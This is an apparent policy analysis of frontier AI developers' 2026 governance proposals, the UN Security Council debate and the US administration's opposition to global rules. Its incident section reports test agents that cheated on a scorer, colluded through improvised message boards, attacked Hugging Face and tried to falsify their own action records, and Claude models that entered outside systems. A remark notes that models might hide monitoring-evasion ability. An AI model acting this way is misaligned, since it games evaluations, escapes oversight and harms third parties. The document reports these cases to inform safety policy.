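# Whether frontier AI developers' calls for governance can be squared with their governments' conduct

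## Who is asking for rules, and what their governments say

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions on almost any subject and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The main American-owned developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek. During 2026 the heads of several of the American companies asked governments for binding rules on their technology. The United States government, under whose law they work, rejected global rules and endorsed self-policing by the industry. Can anyone trust these companies to act as neutral guardians, setting or keeping safety rules without favouring themselves, their state or their customers?

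### Two days in New York

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would have no part in any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Kovac reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). Trump likened people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change, which he falsely called a hoax. He conceded that "we have to be careful", but said he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told a summit in New Delhi in February that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

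The next day the UN Security Council, the 15-member body for international peace and security, discussed the same subject. France held the Council's presidency that month and had called the meeting. Four invited speakers briefed the ministers and ambassadors.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wanted common international standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted fast, accurate reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels through which governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn one another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify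 commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

The other two speakers do not run frontier developers. Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models. He asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, which are records of what an AI system did during a task, and for wider use of open-source tools. He was the only speaker to warn against fear-based talk about AI, and he said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry" between a few powerful companies and countries and everyone else. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism and agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

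Altman went furthest in disclaiming his own industry's authority. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco" could not make the most important decisions alone, and that countries that compete and dislike each other had cooperated over powerful technologies before.

Kratsios then spoke for the United States. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he said worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits.

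Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the company heads were right to say that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". Britain would use its leadership of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. He wanted states to write common rules within the UN and to keep AI from developing faster than people can understand and control its risks, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua's Chinese service in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia's deputy ambassador, named in their account as Alexander Lepkin, agreed that humans must keep control but wanted each state to set its own controls.

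China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked the American position without naming the United States. He warned against "digital hegemony" and against forcing countries to take sides, and recommended open-source models, which is how Chinese developers release much of their work. He also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). His stated position is the opposite of Kratsios's. But before the General Assembly opened, the leaders of more than 20 countries had urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, and neither China nor the United States signed, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). No Chinese developer briefed the Council alongside the Americans, although the organisers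 had invited DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot to make statements.

The American refusal carried extra weight in the Security Council, because the Council's resolutions can bind every UN member and any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain) can veto one. Two of the five had just told the meeting that they did not want rules imposed from above. Washington was still willing to discuss some arrangements with other countries. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that in the same week the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. This is close to one of Amodei's requests, though it would be arranged between two governments outside the UN.

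### What had prompted the appeals

AI researchers have warned about loss of control for years. In the summer of 2026 the companies had accidents to point to.

In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by themselves, to work on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but some received impossible tasks by mistake, and while looking for ways to cheat they found a way to leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The agents seem to have attacked mainly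 to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

The best public account of the incident comes from an outside investigation that OpenAI chose to allow, on its own terms. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact anything non-public. METR said that OpenAI made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those flagged in the text. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted that it had worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from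 letting investigators in, and that this worry had affected some drafting decisions.

Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). By the end of the month it had announced that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. Its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed that case, and a wider search of 481 million found no others, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). Google has also disclosed safety incidents.

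OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over an obscure German wiki and turned it into another message board. This time a group of outside researchers, the Nightingale Collective, had found the roughly 18,000 posts and published them. OpenAI responded that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour. Unsurprisingly, all four speakers at the Security Council raised the reporting or disclosure of incidents.

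The public appeals began on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling on developers to "pace" the frontier, meaning to deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Martin, a former Treasury official, ranks the Hugging Face attack first among the causes. He also points to an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid bioweapons, and to warnings from scientists that had slowly accumulated. Trump responded on social media by calling the threat a hoax, singling out Amodei and reminding the companies that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power"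 over them, as Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

### What can bind a developer

The reminder was accurate, at least about a developer's legal position. A frontier developer is an ordinary company with offices, employees and data centres, and the government of the place where it is incorporated can pass laws about its products, inspect it, fine it or prosecute its managers. A home government can also act without a new statute. Roytburg noted that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare step against an American company, and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

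Foreign governments have less power over AI developers than the developers' home governments do. They can set conditions for selling a model in their own markets, but they cannot easily send inspectors into an office in California. This limit matters for the incidents of 2026 because the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal test runs. A law that covers only finished products on sale might not have covered those runs.

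Three kinds of commitment come up in the debate, and speakers often switch between them. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes and can change. Anthropic noted at the time that more than 16 frontier companies had pledged to follow safety and security plans ahead of an international AI summit in Paris, and it cited its own plan as the first of its kind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and company heads signed six days after the Security Council session, is also voluntary. Such promises hold only as long as the company is willing to keep them, as Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in September 2026 when Anthropic withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from it.

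National law applies whether or not the company agrees, and courts and regulators can enforce it. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reported that Amodei had already asked for some of this in June, when he called for compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. But national law mostly applies only within a country's borders.

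An international agreement binds states, and it generally reaches companies only when each state applies it through its own law. So Altman and Amodei were asking a room of foreign ministers for safeguards that the US government would have to enforce on their companies. Each state would also need a way to check that the others were policing their own developers, which is why Amodei's list included verification. The UN has no such agreement or means of checking for frontier AI. It has the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as a platform for discussion.

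### Neutral between whom?

People who call the developers biased, or who defend them as fair, can mean quite different things by it.

Neutrality between firms means supporting a safety rule regardless of which company it hurts. Common testing standards are easiest to meet for companies that already employ large safety teams. Delangue's compulsory traces would burden companies that keep their systems closed more than a business built around sharing, like his. Each of the three executives asked for something his own company could probably accept, though this isn't evidence of bad faith.

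A developer could deal fairly with every competitor and still not be neutral between states. It could want its own country to stay ahead, or its government could want this on its behalf. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Fu's complaint about hegemony concerned this kind of advantage. A country that expects to depend on either OpenAI or Anthropic has little interest in whether one gains on the other.

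Neutrality between uses means holding every customer and purpose to the same limits. A company might refuse everyone help with biological weapons and still exempt its own country's armed forces from other limits. Other speakers in New York that week discussed military AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned of "killer robots", and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine said that AI might soon begin deciding what happens on the battlefield. The requests that Xinhua attributed to Altman and Amodei did not include a limit on weapons that choose their own targets.

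### Four questions that the debate runs together

People arguing over the September appeals often treat doubts about the companies as doubts about the rules. It helps to ask separately whether a proposal is sound, whether the proposer is sincere, whether the proposer is free to act on it, and whether the proposer's government can carry it out.

Whether a rule is sound depends on what it would do if enforced. Altman's motives do not affect whether a shared system for reporting AI incidents would reduce the danger. Bengio, who has no frontier developer to protect, asked for much the same system at the same meeting, which does not prove the idea right but makes it hard to dismiss as a company's invention.

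The companies' sincerity is harder to judge. ABC News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each released new models within about a week of their first calls to pace the frontier, which casts doubt on their sincerity. But Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would again, and Martin describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept restraint if the others did but none will risk going first. A sincere company in that position might well keep releasing models, as an insincere one would, so the releases alone are weak evidence either way.

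Even a sincere chief executive may not be free to act, because investors can punish a company for slowing down and a president who has threatened the companies can retaliate if they disagree with him. Martin noted that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

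Finally, the government needs regulatory capacity, meaning the legal powers, staff, technical skill and access to check a developer and enforce rules, and it must be willing to use that capacity. In September 2026 the United States had jurisdiction over the developers but refused to join any global scheme. Britain was eager for one but could not get access to Anthropic's newest model before its release.

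The right response depends on which of these questions has a bad answer. If a proposal is unsound, governments should drop it. If the proposal is sound but the company is insincere, they have even more reason to write it into law rather than rely on the company's promise. Pressing a sincere company harder will achieve little if its own government stands in the way. A new law won't help much either unless someone in the government can inspect a model.

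## What the developers propose and why they think they should be heard

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appealed for limits on AI within hours of one another, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. Their written plans, however, differ on most practical points, including who could stop a company from releasing a model.

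### Anthropic's route from disclosure to a speed limit

For several years Anthropic asked lawmakers mainly for transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the serious risks would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the danger. The company instead backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

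Amodei now thinks that stage is over, largely because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how serious a threat frontier models pose to computer security. He wants the next stage to be modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Any developer whose model used more than a set amount of computing power would have to let a qualified outside party test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, a practical concern for Anthropic, which the Pentagon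 has designated a supply-chain risk.

That plan would hold back dangerous models without slowing the field as a whole. In January 2026 Amodei still considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. But support for a slowdown was growing inside the companies. In June Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause together, Quartz (2026) reported. In July 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

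Amodei changed his position in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. And the attack on Hugging Face had made him think about what a similar swarm of agents could do with greater abilities. He feared that within six to twelve months one could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

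1. Every frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult for competitors and would need government support.
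3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

People had been calling for a pause since 2023, but Amodei thinks the early calls made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that spending even one or two extra years on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

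In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned the plan into a five-part outline for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would restrict the use of AI to build better AI. Finally, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the law would pace the frontier itself, by which Amodei means blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

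The blocking power also covers more than it did in the earlier plan. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, quotes a passage in which Amodei extends it from commercial releases to training and internal use. It could then cover internal test runs like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

The speed limit is the most concrete of the new ideas. Amodei describes AI's contribution to AI research as a spectrum. At one end, models write code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same. To keep companies away from that end, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend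 the wait substantially.

In Lifland's median estimate, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. The estimates are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland likes the mechanism but wants a longer wait. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than have officials judge each model's safety, because he thinks current science can't determine whether a model is safe.

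### OpenAI's limits and the quarrel over how to measure them

Amodei mostly fears AI that companies have built badly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo published on the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while continuing to build smarter AI.

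*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the memo, quotes the memo's two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second would require companies to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of having no limits. Neither principle contains a number, and someone has to decide which safeguards are sufficient. Still, a limit that rises only after proof of safety can be a real one. Drug companies, for example, must complete one stage of trials before starting the next.

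Any such limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had offered one on 22 November. It is perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p(i) is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position i, in a text of N tokens, the loss is

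L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing blindly among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers take the measurement after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards.

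Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's own models, although they showed competitors where the company stood. He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage, according to passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) showed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen seven times as fast since February, by about 0.156 a year. The measurements cover 13 models and use a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. An industry-wide limit would need test material that every company could use, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its code to rivals.

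Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most damaging objection is that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which now produces much of what makes models capable. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show this. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let o3, the more capable model, through.

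Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he believes carries a greater risk of producing AI that departs from human intentions. He had evidence for this from his own company. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that flawed ones seem to have contributed to some of the recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies held at a limit could also spend the time finding better ways to train models.

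Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: overall capability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His first objection seems to rule out using loss as the only limit, but it doesn't defeat Pachocki's proposal, which already allowed for other measurements. The extra measures also have problems. For example, a model that can evade monitoring might hide that ability during a test.

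Anthropic's earlier plan would use computing power to decide which models need testing, which is a weaker measure than either. On the day Kaplan replied, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, often far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A threshold of 10^26 would have missed those models. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz preferred perplexity to computing power as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from companies using their computing power more efficiently.

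### Who could stop a release

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy documents of five companies and finds the sharpest disagreement over whether anyone should be able to slow or stop frontier development. Anthropic would give that power to a new government agency. Microsoft's 2023 proposal was at least as strong. It asked for a regulator that would license both powerful models before deployment and the data centres that train them. Companies would have to tell the regulator in advance about large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving system. Microsoft wrote this when models were far weaker and has since become a more ambitious developer itself, so the proposal may be a poor guide to what it would accept now. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI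 division, took a much vaguer position in late 2026, when he told Axios that there was no way forward without regulation.

OpenAI is more cautious. It would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing federal body, into the government's main testing centre, but it does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Under the November memo's scheme, CAISI's testers would therefore have no clear power to stop a release if they disagreed with a company's claim that its safeguards were sufficient. According to Kaplan, Pachocki imagined each company adopting the common limits individually.

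Google proposes the Federal AI Regulation Organization, or FARO, which the industry would pay for and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. Pielemeier and colleagues stress that Google wants certification instead of letting officials block releases at their discretion. This would give companies predictability, and Google and Amodei share a reasonable worry about officials acting on a whim. But developers would be certifying their own work, so someone has to be able to reject a false or careless certificate.

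Meta rejects review before release altogether. In *The Future Is for Everyone*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He would instead let the government examine partly trained models with help from Meta's technical staff. This early access could be useful because officials would see a dangerous ability before Meta had finished the model, but under this plan they could only ask Meta to stop.

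### Who chooses and pays the assessors

The assessors' independence matters almost as much as the blocking power, because a regulator can act only on what it learns. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* described AI safety claims as resting entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. METR's worry about publishing a harsh report on OpenAI illustrates the problem.

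According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic has the most detailed answer. Its framework would assign assessors at random, so a company could not choose a lenient one. An assessor the company had not picked would also have less reason to fear not being invited back. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has already accepted lack this protection while the arrangement is voluntary.

OpenAI wants state laws to require independent audits. Google wants established audit firms to carry them out every year, at first checking only whether a company followed its own stated process. Such an audit can't catch a company whose stated process is too weak. Google also asks for three procedural protections for audited companies. Zuckerberg does not mention outside audits.

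Meanwhile, three of the companies began building an institution of their own. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had expected the industry and the administration to converge on this model. By late September, the companies had named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and planned to proceed alone, although they had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported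 that they planned to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight.

The comparison with FINRA fails here because FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. A standards authority without government backing could publish good rules and perhaps embarrass members who broke them, but it could not make Meta join.

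### What would be binding, and where

Anthropic wants federal law to set a minimum. In the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also says that companies that obey an AI statute should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Both positions would have disadvantages for Anthropic, since a company that wanted only predictable rules would ask for one national standard and a shield against lawsuits.

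OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws that would eventually lead to a national standard, a strategy its policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism." Under its proposal, every state law would require a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. The federal government would keep responsibility for national security and highly technical review, while the states would lead on issues like child safety and education. This is a realistic way to get binding rules while Congress is deadlocked, but the states would only enforce procedures and would have no part in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train.

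The proposals for international rules are much less detailed. Amodei's third step includes possible agreements with China, including a treaty to slow recursive self-improvement. Pielemeier and colleagues liken this treaty to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles. In November Amodei restated the step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips. Missiles were large enough to count by satellite, but a treaty on self-improvement would need inspectors who could see what companies were doing inside their data centres. Amodei concedes that verification is a serious challenge.

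In 2023 and again in 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Such a body would supply the inspectors a treaty needs, but the atomic agency can inspect only where governments have agreed to let it in, so OpenAI's plan also depends on Washington and Beijing. On 30 November Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, an endorsement that commits Google to very little. Zuckerberg writes only about cooperation between the developers and the US government.

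### Why they think they should be heard

The developers' best argument for being heard is that they see the dangers before anyone else. The Anthropic figures that Kaplan published included three models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released. 机器之心 reported that the November model was far more capable than anything Anthropic sold. Nobody outside the company could have known this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside the companies, and offers three kinds of figures to help: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its agents, and where the computing power goes.

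But developers do not always notice the risks they have access to. OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared a makeshift message board, and it discovered the board only after the attack on Hugging Face, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Outsiders found the posts on the German wiki. The developers' knowledge is also easier to share than the argument suggests, since METR took only two days to find a sevenfold acceleration in the figures Pachocki published. Because developers see the risks early, there is a good case for hearing their evidence and a stronger one for requiring them to disclose it. But seeing the risks early gives them no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

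Amodei also argues that a careful company does more good by competing than by staying out, an idea he calls the "race to the top". In Part 2 he explains how this works through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure, and rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic has published.

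This is plausible, and there are signs of it in 2026. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators in September, and within weeks the White House Accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But the evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. His larger claim, that the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, rests on a comparison with a world nobody can observe.

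Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the argument, because a company in the lead can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Anthropic competes on both safety and capabilities and induces rivals to do the same, which he considers a bad trade if even the highest safety standard is still inadequate. Amodei replies that his company has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

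The exchange over perplexity supports the footnote. OpenAI published its figures first, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Here a rival prompted Anthropic to do better at a time when, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was winning the commercial race. A company can apparently set a good example from second place, so the race-to-the-top argument justifies building AI carefully much better than it justifies trying to be first.

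The case for a law is that setting an example isn't enough. Amodei wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had already made the same point, writing that each firm is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Zuckerberg refuses any delay before release, so companies that held back voluntarily would face a competitor that didn't. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break the law, and a statute could remove that obstacle. David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't. He is objecting to the content of Amodei's rules, and a government could answer him by writing different ones.

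This is the soundest part of the developers' case, and it requires the least trust, since a government that took over the job would no longer need to believe in anyone's good intentions. Its weakness is that an American statute would cover every developer working in the United States but none working only in China. Amodei seems to think that the right choices at home could make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees, because he expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, international rules matter most, and those are the rules on which the companies have proposed the least.

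## The US administration's case against global rules, and its record at home

The Trump administration was rejecting global rules for AI well before Altman and Amodei asked for them. In September 2025, Kratsios told an earlier meeting of the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He gave the reasons five months later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

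### The argument for keeping rules national

Kratsios worries most about what countries lose through caution. He argues that nuclear power could have been a foundation for abundance but countries left it unused for decades, and he thinks forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue are spreading a similar fear of AI. In his view, policy that focuses on safety and speculative risks protects dominant companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thinks that centralising control of AI in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use it for tyranny.

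He concludes that governance "must be local", because different people need different things from AI. He accepts that people won't trust AI without safeguards, and he wants regulators to update existing rules for each sector and use. He doesn't object to countries discussing AI, but he told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

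Local rules make sense for a school or a hospital, where the people at risk live under the government that writes the rules, but much less sense for an AI agent that escapes from a test. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the day Kratsios addressed the Council, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. Even excellent Australian rules would have done little to change how a company in California ran its agents, so Australians depended on American rules, over which they have no vote.

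Kratsios describes the international efforts he opposes as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination, but many treaties are neither. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, international inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States. The United States accepted this limit on its freedom because other countries accepted it too.

A more practical objection is that global bodies are slow. Kratsios complains more of bureaucracy than of delay, but delay may be the bigger problem. The Global Dialogue has barely begun, and the disaster Amodei fears could come within a year. No treaty body is likely to be working by then. The delay is a good reason to pass national laws first, but not a reason to have no law at all.

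The administration also fears that rivals will use global bodies against it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it told American officials to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies. The concern is reasonable, since technical standards can favour the companies that help write them. But a country that wants to stop a rival from shaping a standard usually needs to take part in writing it. In the Security Council, the United States can also veto measures its rivals propose.

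Kratsios offers other countries American technology instead of common rules: "They build it; it's yours." He announced a programme to bring partner countries' own companies into American AI exports, new lending to help developing countries pay for imports, and a Tech Prosperity Corps that would send volunteers to help with installation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the approach "innovation sovereignty", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He told governments not to try to build every layer of the technology themselves, and to treat AI mainly as an opportunity.

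This offer is useful to many countries. A government that can run an American model on its own servers gains some control over its data and over how its citizens use the model, but no say in how the developer trained it or in what the developer's next model does during testing. Kratsios pointed out that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He meant this as a sign of success, but it also means that American safety rules affect hundreds of millions of people in other countries.

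### Self-policing, with lawsuits as the backstop

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told CBS News that AI developers are responsible for making their technology safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that fears of AI harming people had gone too far: "I think this is becoming a panic." Roytburg recounts that Trump, in the post that called the threat a hoax, wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

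Sacks wants to rely on product liability as well as goodwill to discipline the companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Product liability lets people harmed by a defective product sue its maker. Developers would decide when a model was ready and pay for the damage if they were wrong. This avoids the main danger of an approval system, that officials delay useful models or punish a company they dislike.

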